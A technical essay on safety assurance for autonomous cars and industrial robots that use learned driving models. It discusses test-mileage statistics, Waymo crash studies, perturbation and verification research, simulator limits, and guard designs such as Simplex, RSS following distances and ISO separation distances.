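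In the early 1990s Butler and Finelli at NASA, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, showed that no feasible amount of testing can confirm the failure rates that regulators expect of critical aircraft software. Confirming a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. As the article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* recounts, they started from the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that matching it would have to be demonstrated over 275 million miles without a death. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale.

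Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes longer than showing that it is no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement (RAND), 5 billion for 50% (Volvo) and 30 billion for 99.9% (Mobileye). The first two must rest on different assumptions, since a large improvement is easier to detect than a small one. The paper criticises all three for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes.

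The rule applies to hours as well as miles. To be 95% confident that its robots hit a worker no more than once in a million operating hours, a factory would need three million hours without such a collision. A hundred robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, would take six years to reach that total.

### Why an update weakens the evidence

The formula uses a single value of λ for all the miles driven. If the developer changes the software halfway through, the miles before the change are evidence about the old version. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, calls the ideal condition "invariance of everything", because only then is all the collected evidence certain to be relevant. Traffic, weather and the districts served would also have to stay the same.

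Waymo's cars drove about 40 million miles without a human driver in 2024. If a company with that mileage released a new model every three months and counted only the current version's miles, each version would drive about 10 million miles. Even without a death, those miles could show only that the version's fatality rate was no higher than 30 per 100 million miles, which is 27 times the human rate.

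Discarding all earlier miles after an update is too strict, because most updates probably do not make a car much worse. The mailing-list post recommends asking how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose design reviews and simulations leave engineers 90% sure that a car has a tenth of the human fatality rate, with a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the bad case from 10% to about 1.4%. This approach needs far fewer miles than the rule of three, but somebody has to justify the initial 90%. After an update, the engineers would also have to justify applying the 1.4% to the new version.

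With conventional code, a developer can change the route planner and show that the braking software is still identical. Retraining a vision-language-action (VLA) model can change any of its billions of parameters, so the developer cannot identify a part whose behaviour must have stayed the same. Once the cars are on the road, crash counts would reveal a general decline in safety sooner than death counts, because crashes are more common. At the rates in the next section, human drivers would have about 41 police-reported crashes in 10 million miles and Waymo's cars about 13, so three months of driving would probably reveal a doubling of the crash rate. It would not reveal a new weakness that rarely causes a crash but often kills when it does.

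### The crash record of driverless fleets

The most detailed independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It covers Waymo's cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It gives no rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

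Companies had to report every crash to NHTSA, however minor, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Removing duplicates and incidents that did not belong in the comparison reduced 1,692 records to 736, of which they considered 159 certainly or possibly reportable. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. For human drivers, they used about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles. They excluded motorways from both datasets because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them.

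Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio in the table is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, so a value below 1 means Waymo had the lower crash rate.

| Crashes | Waymo crashes | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Car ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
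| Vehicle behind ran into the car | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction is solid, even though it rests on a subjective judgement. Teoh and colleagues rejected 308 incidents with driverless Waymo cars as too minor to be reportable. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if about 139 of those (45%) were in fact reportable. In the whole sample, the companies had noted some police involvement in 16% of the rejected incidents. If the same share of Waymo's 308 were added back, its rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

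The results for pedestrians and cyclists are much weaker, since both intervals include 1. The reduction in injuries is partly due to nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes having nobody on board. The areas compared do not match exactly, because the figures for human drivers in San Francisco include Oakland and other surrounding towns. Waymo's advantage varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin its rate was about 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

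A large study of ordinary crashes provides very little evidence about deaths. No one died in the Waymo crashes, but at the human rate in the same data, human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and a 33% chance of having none. By the rule of three, Waymo's fatal crash rate could still be as high as 2.7 times the human rate.

Waymo's researchers reached similar results in two papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million miles, and Teoh and colleagues cite a 55% lower crash rate from it. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo told Claims Journal (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026) that its cars had been in 79% fewer injury crashes over that distance. Waymo's researchers dealt with the reporting gap differently, by adding an estimate of unreported crashes or by counting only crashes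 that are hard to hide, such as those in which an airbag opens. Because the different methods gave similar results, those results are less likely to be caused by either method. However, the studies share much of their data, and the IIHS took its mileage figures from Waymo's second paper.

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a later company figure of 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and adds that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Even 170 million miles without a death would be 102 million short of the requirement.

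Crash counts also miss some hazards. For example, a car that delays an ambulance can lead to a death that no crash database records. An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA lists cars that block ambulances or pass school buses, and reports that NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles obstructing police and other emergency services.

### Disturbing the camera images of a driving VLA

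No robotaxi fleet driven by a VLA has a comparable public record, so researchers test the models on recorded drives. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who both work for NVIDIA, tested Alpamayo R1, an earlier NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters. They took 1,996 driving clips and altered the camera images in eight ways: random noise at four strengths, darkening, brightening, and fog at two densities. This produced 15,968 pairs of a clip and a disturbance, or "attack". For each pair, the model proposed a path of 64 points and gave a short reason for it, such as that the vehicle ahead was braking.

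The researchers measured the average distance between the model's path and the recorded one. On undisturbed images, this error ranged from 1.31 metres for keeping a lane to 3.11 metres for right turns. They allowed noise to increase the error by less than 15%, which they call the error budget, and looked for the highest noise level σ that stayed within it. Across all clips, the limit was σ = 50.

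Disturbances also changed the model's stated reason in 34% of the pairs. In those cases the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. These figures combine the shifts at all 64 points, so they do not mean that the car would end up 21.8 metres away. The path shifted no more when the reason was completely rewritten than when it was partly edited. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort the changed cases into six bands of severity. The last column below shows how many fell into the two worst bands, and the column before it is calculated from the researchers' counts.

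| Driving task | Clips | Highest σ within budget | Pairs with a changed reason | Severe share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lane | 213 | 50 | 26% | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 40% | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 28% | 6.8% |
| Obeying a stop signal | 302 | 70 | 25% | 11.8% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 36% | 8.8% |
| Edging right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 39% | 13.6% |

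A single noise limit in the ODD, such as "safe up to σ = 50", would hide the differences between these tasks. Edging past a parked van seems to fail at lower noise, because the car has to locate the lane markings to within centimetres, though seven clips are too few to prove much. Stop signals tolerate the strongest noise in the test, but failures there are about four times as likely to be severe as in lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute this to the kind of decision, since a car that drifts in its lane is only slightly off course, while one that mistakes "stop" for "go" ends up far from where it should be. They propose that the ODD give a noise limit and a share of severe failures for each task.

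The evidence for different severities is better than the evidence for different noise limits. At σ = 70, the average error over the classified clips was 2.214 metres and the budget was 2.209, so a difference of five millimetres determined whether the overall limit was 50 or 70. When the researchers resampled the clips, the limit for stop signals reached 70 in only 56% of the samples, and the limit for intersections did so in 58%. A percentage budget also allows the most extra error on the tasks the model already does worst, with 47 centimetres for right turns but only 20 for keeping a lane. The counts also do not fit the researchers' remark that failures at intersections are rare, since the model changed its reason there more often than when keeping a lane.

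The test also replayed recordings, so the model's mistakes did not affect what it saw next, and nobody could see whether a bad path would have ended in a crash. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore describe the two worst bands as a stand-in for real severity, and the 15% budget as reasonable but arbitrary.

### Proofs about neural networks

A developer can test many noise levels and still miss a failure that lies between two of them. Formal verification can cover the untested levels because it calculates what a network can do for every input in a set. One common technique, bound propagation, starts with a range of inputs and calculates bounds on the output of each layer in turn. For example, a neuron might compute 2a − b and output zero if the result is negative. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, and the output lies between 0 and 2. Repeating this for every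 neuron gives a range that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs, though it may also include values the network cannot produce.

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied this to steering in the CARLA simulator. They trained four small networks that turn a camera image into a steering angle, two for a highway and two for a city road. For each road, they trained one network only on clear weather and the other also on fog, night and low sun. The networks ranged from 5,152 to 101,888 neurons. The car drove at a constant 20 mph, and the networks controlled only the steering.

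For each point on the route, the researchers rendered a clear image and, say, a foggy one from exactly the same position, and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier then had to cover one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of independent pixels. To decide how much steering error is acceptable, the researchers used a simple model of a car with wheelbase L and speed v. If a steering error Δδ lasts for T seconds, the car moves sideways by

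y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane. The researchers fitted T = 1.85 seconds to laps on the highway, which gave a largest acceptable error of 0.84 degrees. They certified a network for a condition if its average steering deviation over the lap could not exceed this limit, even if the fog changed strength from one point to the next.

Excluding the clear-weather cases, which pass by definition, the proof and the simulated drive agreed in ten of the 12 combinations of network, road and condition. In the other two, the network stayed in its lane but the researchers could not certify it, because some sequence of changing fog or darkness would push the average over the limit. No network they certified left its lane in the simulated drive. One calculation took a few minutes, about as long as driving a lap. On the city road it covered 133 points, and testing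 ten strengths of fog or darkness at each point would mean 10¹³³ combinations.

The proof concerns an average over blended images, so it does not show that the car stays in its lane in fog. A half-strength blend of a clear and a foggy picture does not necessarily look like half as much fog. The average can also stay within the limit despite a long drift in one bend, if the rest of the lap goes well. This may have happened on the city road, where the car left its lane in full fog when driven by the network trained in clear weather, although its average deviation was only 69% of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failure to a blend at 41% strength (s = 0.41), where the deviation reaches 101% of the limit. But the laps were in full fog, so this does not explain why the car left its lane. The researchers have not yet run laps at intermediate strengths.

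They also stress that "certified" has no regulatory meaning here. Still, the method provides a guarantee for a continuous range of conditions, which no test drive can, and an assessor with access to the weights could repeat the calculation.

It is far from working on a VLA. Ghalan and colleagues had to train small networks to imitate a larger one because the cost of verification rises with size, and extra depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider at the same number of neurons. Alpamayo R1 has 10 billion parameters. Parameters and neurons are different units, but the gap is still several orders of magnitude. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues consider it unlikely that traditional verification methods will scale to modern networks at all. They recommend statistical guarantees, based on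 the probability of failure when each input x counts according to how often it occurs in service, O(x):

probability of failure = sum of O(x) over all inputs x that the network gets wrong

IEC 61508 uses the same quantity for conventional safety functions, under the name "probability of failure on demand". In city traffic, however, nobody knows O(x) for the rare scenes that matter most, and estimating it takes many miles of driving.

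### When the same test gives different results

A model that samples its outputs may respond differently to the same input, which makes it harder to test and debug. Suppose the car's vision-language-action (VLA) model chooses a path into a pedestrian in 1% of runs of the same scene. A single test would miss the fault 99% of the time. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure probability in that scene is below 1%. Testing each of 1,000 scenes this way would take about 300,000 runs.

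Developers can fix the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. A failed test will then fail again when rerun, which makes the cause easier to find. But the test covers only one of the many paths the model might generate on the road. This problem disappears if the car always uses the model's most probable output.

Even then, rounding remains a second source of variation, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the rounded result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and the order can depend on the chip, the software version and how many inputs the program processes at once. The differences are usually tiny, but when two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model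 chooses, and every later token depends on that choice. A test on a data-centre computer may therefore end differently from the same test on the car's own chip. Developers can force a fixed order, though this usually slows the program, and they should run the final tests on the hardware and software that they will ship.

Simulator results can also vary between runs. To prevent this, Ghalan and colleagues had to hold CARLA's time step constant, make each steering command take effect at the intended moment and turn off background texture loading. They left out rain because CARLA renders it partly at random.

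Random variation can also distort a comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared each disturbed run with one undisturbed run of the same clip. If the model sampled its answers, some of the reasons would have changed even without a disturbance, and only repeated runs on the undisturbed clips could show how many.

### Simulated roads and generated scenarios

A simulator can repeatedly test how a car reacts to a child in its path without endangering anyone. How useful the results are depends on whether the car would react the same way to the real scene. Ghalan and colleagues found that images can look alike and still produce different reactions. They first tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced the CARLA simulator's foggy images fairly well and explained about 85% of the variation in the road area. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's.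 The formulas they tried for night failed in the same way. CARLA's fog is also an imitation, and the study did not compare it with real fog.

A developer can check a simulator against reality by recording real drives, rebuilding them in the simulator and running the same model on both versions. If the model's paths differ much between the two, the simulator is unsuitable for that condition, however realistic its images look. If the paths match, the result supports using the simulator only for conditions similar to the recorded ones. Those are mostly harmless, because few developers have recordings of events such as a child running into the road. A less realistic simulator can still help find faults, and Hodge and colleagues cite work in which a crude simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. Faults found this way need to be checked on the real machine, and a simulated drive without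 faults counts as evidence only if the simulator is credible for the condition tested.

Generative models can now write test scenarios. Hodge and colleagues give a language model the requirements and a description of the machine and its surroundings, and it writes a scenario as structured text, with details such as the positions of obstacles and goals. A second language model reviews the scenario, and a simulator runs the improved version. If the machine comes close to failing, the program generates similar scenarios; otherwise, it generates different ones. It then groups the failures to find the conditions that triggered them. All of this runs on a laptop, and Hodge and colleagues report that it finds more edge cases than the methods they compared it with.

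Generating scenarios with a language model is a good way to find the unknown hazardous scenarios of SOTIF, but not to estimate risk. The model proposes a blocked aisle because similar text occurred in its training data or because it was prompted for something difficult, regardless of how often the aisle is really blocked. If the robot fails in 30 of 1,000 generated scenarios, its failure rate in the factory could be much higher or lower than 3%.

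Generative models can also produce the simulated world. NVIDIA's OmniDreams (2026) generates the surroundings of a simulated car in real time as the car drives. Such a simulator learns from recorded drives what a street looks like and how other road users behave, and the driving model may have learned from the same recordings. If those recordings contain no flooded underpasses, the driving model may not recognise one, and the simulator may never produce one or may show the car driving through as if the water were shallow. The driving model then passes the test because the simulator's training data has the same gap as its own.

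A simulator exposes fewer of a driving model's faults when both fail on the same scenes. Suppose the driving model mishandles 10% of unusual scenes and the simulator cannot reproduce 10% of them. The simulator misses one in ten of the driving model's faults if the two sets of scenes are unrelated, and all of them if the sets are identical. The same problem arises when one language model is used to check another's scenarios, since two models trained on similar text may miss the same hazards.

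Developers can reduce the overlap by building the simulator from different data than the driving model, by modelling water and friction with physics instead of learning them, and by taking scenarios from accident reports. They can measure it by checking, after each fleet incident on the road, whether the simulator had already produced anything similar and whether the driving model had failed in that simulation. Waymo's cars drove into standing water in 2026, so a developer could start by having its simulator generate a flooded street.

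## Keeping the safety function separate from the model

Tests and proofs do not yet justify trusting a VLA with people's lives, but engineers can build the machine so that a wrong output does no harm. Factories have long done this with light curtains, rows of light beams across an opening. When a hand breaks a beam, the press behind the curtain stops, whatever it was doing.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain the reasoning behind such designs. Under what they call the dependability perspective, engineers must understand every critical component almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they trust the learned components as little as possible and add simpler "guards" that engineers do understand. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers instead gather evidence about the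 learned component itself. Most real designs fall between the two.

A guard reduces what engineers have to verify. It only has to check the path that the VLA has just proposed, in the scene the car is in, so engineers don't have to show that the VLA proposes a safe path in every possible scene. Testing also provides stronger evidence of reliability when the guard is conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Without that prior confidence, the chance of another n hours without a failure is only about 50%.

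### Freedom from interference and ASIL decomposition

If the VLA and the guard share a computer, ISO 26262 requires the carmaker to develop both to the higher of their two ASILs, unless it can show freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one component cannot spread to the other and violate a safety requirement. The VLA's software could interfere mainly by overwriting the guard's memory, taking up so much processor time that the guard runs late, or sending it corrupted data. Engineers prevent this with memory protection, reserved processor time, and checks on every message, or they put the guard on its own chip.

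The carmaker can also lower the ASIL of a component through decomposition, which splits a safety requirement between two redundant components. ISO 26262 permits these splits:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two parts add up to the level of the original goal. For the imagined car, the goal of not following a path that hits a pedestrian is rated ASIL D. The useful split is D + QM, in which the guard must meet ASIL D and the VLA needs only ordinary quality management. Splitting the goal into B + B would not help much, because even ASIL B requires methods that do not fit a VLA.

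Under this split, each component must be able to meet the requirement on its own, so a guard that catches only half of the paths that would hit pedestrians does not qualify. The components must also be independent, which is stricter than freedom from interference because it rules out shared causes of failure. For example, a dirty camera that feeds both the VLA and the guard could make both fail, even if neither program accesses the other's memory. The carmaker must still test the combined system to ASIL D.

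### The Simplex pattern

Decomposition does not specify how a guard should intervene. The best-known design for this is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. Sha described it in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a rule for switching between them.

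Before the machine runs, engineers work out the recovery region R, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. A state x might consist of the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The machine then repeats four steps, perhaps ten times a second:

1. The complex controller, such as a VLA, proposes a command u.
2. The switching rule calculates every state the machine could reach before the next check if it carried out u.
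3. If all of those states lie in R, the machine carries out u.
4. If any of them lies outside R, the simple controller takes over.

In symbols, the machine accepts u only if

Reach(x, u, Δt) ⊆ R

where Δt is the time until the next check. If the machine starts in R, every accepted command leaves it in R, so the simple controller can always rescue it. A bad command from the VLA can make the ride slow or jerky, but it cannot cause the accident that R excludes.

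The rule has to trigger the switch early because machines have inertia. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h five metres from a wall, no controller can prevent the crash. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes the same arrangement without using the name Simplex, and also requires that the machine can still reach a safe state when the switch happens.

ISO/IEC also describes a "safety cage", which limits the AI's commands instead of replacing them, for example by capping the robot's speed near people. If the limits are too tight, they largely determine how the machine behaves, and its owner gains little from the AI. A third option is to let several models vote. ISO/IEC considers any one of the three options sufficient, although voting helps only if the models do not all make the same mistake.

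### A following distance for the car

To use Simplex in the car, engineers need a formula for the edge of R. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, proposed one in 2017 as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The minimum distance to a vehicle ahead in the same lane is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the response time of the car behind. During ρ, the formula assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates as hard as it can, at a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at b_max or less.

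Suppose both vehicles travel at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and the car responds within 0.5 seconds. Its conventional controller limits its acceleration to 2 m/s². The car can brake at 7 m/s², and the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s².

- The car covers 6.9 metres at its original speed during the response time.
- Acceleration adds 0.25 metres.
- Braking from the new speed of 14.9 m/s takes 15.8 metres.
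- The vehicle ahead covers 12.1 metres while it brakes, which the formula subtracts.

The resulting minimum gap is about 11 metres, and the simple controller brakes if the gap becomes any smaller. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 4 m/s², the minimum would rise to about 23 metres if the vehicle ahead could still brake at 8 m/s².

The guarantee depends on these assumptions. If the vehicle ahead hits a lorry and stops dead, its braking distance is almost zero, and the car behind needs a gap of about 23 metres even on a dry road. Engineers could assume this all the time, but other drivers would keep moving into the gap. RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where somebody may be hidden from view, which require more information about the scene than a gap and two speeds.

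### A separation distance for the robot

Factories use a similar rule, speed and separation monitoring, which stops or slows a robot before a person can reach it. The rule used to be in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, most of which is now part of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2. The new edition covers the separation distance in a binding annex. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. Its companion, ISO 10218-1:2025, has a separate class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, whose control systems usually need only PL b, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions.

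The formula from ISO/TS 15066, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it, is

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose the imagined robot drives towards a worker at 1 m/s. The table uses the reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the stopping time of 0.43 seconds that *Safe physical HRI* (2019) used for a robot arm. The table's last three values are assumptions. At 2 m/s, with the same braking force, the stopping time doubles to 0.86 seconds.

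| Term | Meaning | At 1 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks, at 1.6 m/s, until the robot stands still | 0.85 m | 1.54 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot travels before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.22 m | 0.86 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
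| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| S_p | Minimum separation | about 1.5 m | about 2.9 m |

More than half of the distance at 1 m/s comes from the person's walking, so slower robots still need plenty of room. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites methods that let the robot keep working with a person much closer, about 0.2 metres away, by calculating everywhere the person and the robot could be in the next moment. These methods need continuous measurements of the person's posture, which a light curtain cannot provide.

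The inputs to the separation calculation also need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation of 0.236 metres for the UR10e, a common robot arm, moving at 5 m/s, before any allowance for the sensor. It assumes the arm stops within 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres. But an arm that brakes at a constant rate from 5 m/s and stops in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres, which would increase the separation to about 0.44 metres.

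ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards that arise when a robot arm moves around on a mobile platform. The makers of the imagined robot therefore also need ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

### Why neither check has to understand the model

The two formulas use speeds, distances, reaction times and braking performance, none of which depends on how the VLA generated its path or the explanation it produced. A developer could replace the VLA with a random number generator, and the car would still keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The evidence for the guard also remains valid after the developer retrains the VLA, as long as the brakes, sensors and speed limits stay the same.

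The VLA still affects the risk because its behavior affects how often the guard has to intervene. Suppose a protective stop fails once in 10,000 demands. If the robot triggers it once a day, a failure occurs about every 27 years on average. If a new version of the VLA drives closer to people and triggers it ten times a day, a failure occurs about every 2.7 years.

### What a guard can detect without machine learning

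A guard can only keep the machine away from things it detects. For cars, this is the most serious objection to the pattern, because a system that reliably recognises pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights is likely to use machine learning itself. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs. The "world model" in the table is the machine's internal picture of its surroundings, such as a list of nearby vehicles and their speeds.

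| | Design | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perceives and acts without a guard | Not assured |
| 2 | AI with a conventional backup guard that has its own simple sensing | Assured by the backup |
| 3 | AI with a conventional check on its actions, based on the AI's world model | Not assurable |
| 4 | AI with both the action check and the backup guard | Assured; the backup intervenes less often |
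| 5 | AI with an action check that uses a separate learned world model | Not assurable |
| 6 | Different learned perception systems build one world model, which the AI and an action check share | Weakly assured |
| 7 | Shared world model and action check, plus the backup guard | Assured; the backup intervenes less often |
| 8 | Shared world model and action check, plus several backup guards for different driving situations | Assured, if the system that selects the guard is assured too |

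An RSS check that takes its distances from the VLA's own perception belongs in row 3. Even if the formula and its code are correct, the check will approve a path through a pedestrian the perception system has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of two proposals: NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, which is meant to keep a car out of unsafe situations, and REDriver, which checks planned paths against Chinese traffic law.

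Adding a second learned perception system reduces risk less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million cases. But some scenes are hard for any system. If the second system also fails in just 1% of the cases where the first fails, both fail together about once in a million cases, a hundred times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove independence, and point out that collecting more examples of difficult scenes does not make those scenes rarer.

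For a factory robot, the objection is weak. Certified laser scanners measure the distance to whatever is nearby and do not need to distinguish a person from a trolley. The robot will sometimes stop for a trolley and lose a little time. Developers who use deep learning to locate people more precisely take on more work. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional safety standards then require worst-case computing times and an account of what happens when the hardware fails, because both affect the separation distance.

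A car can use part of the same solution, since radar and lidar detect obstacles without classifying them. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that put an unlabelled box around every object would not have needed the classification, but it would still have needed to track the box's movement.

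Simple sensing does not cover every hazard. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that automatic emergency brakes helped prevent rear-end collisions but not side collisions at intersections. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and emergency braking suits only some of them. The cause arguably hardly matters in the last second, when the car can only brake or swerve, but the guard would still have to choose correctly between the two. The label "assured" in the table therefore applies to the car only as far as its backup guard covers the hazards, and today's emergency brakes do not cover enough of them.

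Developers can also change the task to suit the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle on its own track instead of a shared street. They also propose "micro-ODDs", narrow driving situations that each have their own guard. In dense traffic, the guard could be forward radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it would monitor the road further ahead, using cameras and conventional image processing, and slow the vehicle earlier.

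### Harms that a distance rule misses

Suppose a worker asks the robot for cleaning fluid and it brings a bottle of acid. It moves slowly, keeps its distance and puts the bottle down gently. The scanner would not stop it, because the danger is in the bottle's contents. ISO 10218-2 does not cover handling loads that are dangerous by nature, such as acids or molten metal.

Engineers can sometimes turn such a hazard into a condition that a conventional guard can check. A barcode reader in the gripper could compare the bottle with a list of what each station may receive, and the gripper would lift only permitted items. A scale in the arm could detect that a supposedly empty bin still holds castings. These checks are as easy to verify as a separation distance, but they work only for hazards that engineers have anticipated, and the barcode check fails if someone has refilled the bottle with something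 else.

The guard can therefore be simpler when the robot has a narrower range of tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that when a system has a specific function, engineers can work out its hazards from that function and the system's environment. For a general-purpose model, they would have to consider everything people might ask it to do. If a robot may carry only 40 listed items, its guard needs a table with 40 entries, but if it may carry anything, the guard has to account for chemistry, electricity and food allergies.

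Cars have a similar blind spot, since a car can keep every RSS distance while it blocks a fire engine.

### False stops

A guard that brakes for a plastic bag can cause a crash. If it checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, one car would brake needlessly about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would brake needlessly about 360 times a day. At 50 km/h, a following driver who takes a second to react and brakes equally hard needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid a collision, and many drivers leave less.

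The crash counts by Teoh and colleagues do not show whether any of the 13 vehicles that rear-ended a Waymo car did so after a false stop.

Engineers can require three alarms in a row before the car brakes. This prevents braking in response to isolated sensor errors but delays every justified stop by 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels another 2.8 metres. The delay has to be included in the RSS response time, so the car must follow other vehicles at a greater distance.

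Nuclear power stations handle the same trade-off with three layers. An operational system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it nears the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system acts only if both have failed. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to a car. The main AI detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard detects only an obstruction and would brake hard at the last moment. A separate AI-based safety system between the two could also treat the object as an unknown obstruction, but change lanes early enough to avoid hard braking.

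Nobody has to prove that the middle layer is safe, because safety depends on the emergency guard. The middle layer only has to make emergency stops rare enough to be tolerable, and a developer can measure that in ordinary driving. This approach handles frequent stops well, although each remaining false stop is as dangerous as before.

### When stopping is dangerous

Simplex works best when the simple controller has a simple task. In a four-wheeled robot, it cuts the drive power and applies the brakes. On a freeway, where a car cannot safely stop in its lane, the controller would have to find the hard shoulder, check that it is free and steer there, which requires recognising lanes. Bloomfield and Rushby note that software can detect lanes without machine learning, though such software may also be hard to verify. The imagined car avoids most of this problem because its ODD covers only city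 districts and speeds up to a set limit.

A walking robot does not have that option. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The researchers, who work for Siemens, set up a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, picked up and put down a one-inch cube. A light curtain guarded the open side. When something interrupted the curtain, a certified safety controller sent a stop signal to the robot by radio, and the robot's own software had to bring it to a balanced halt.

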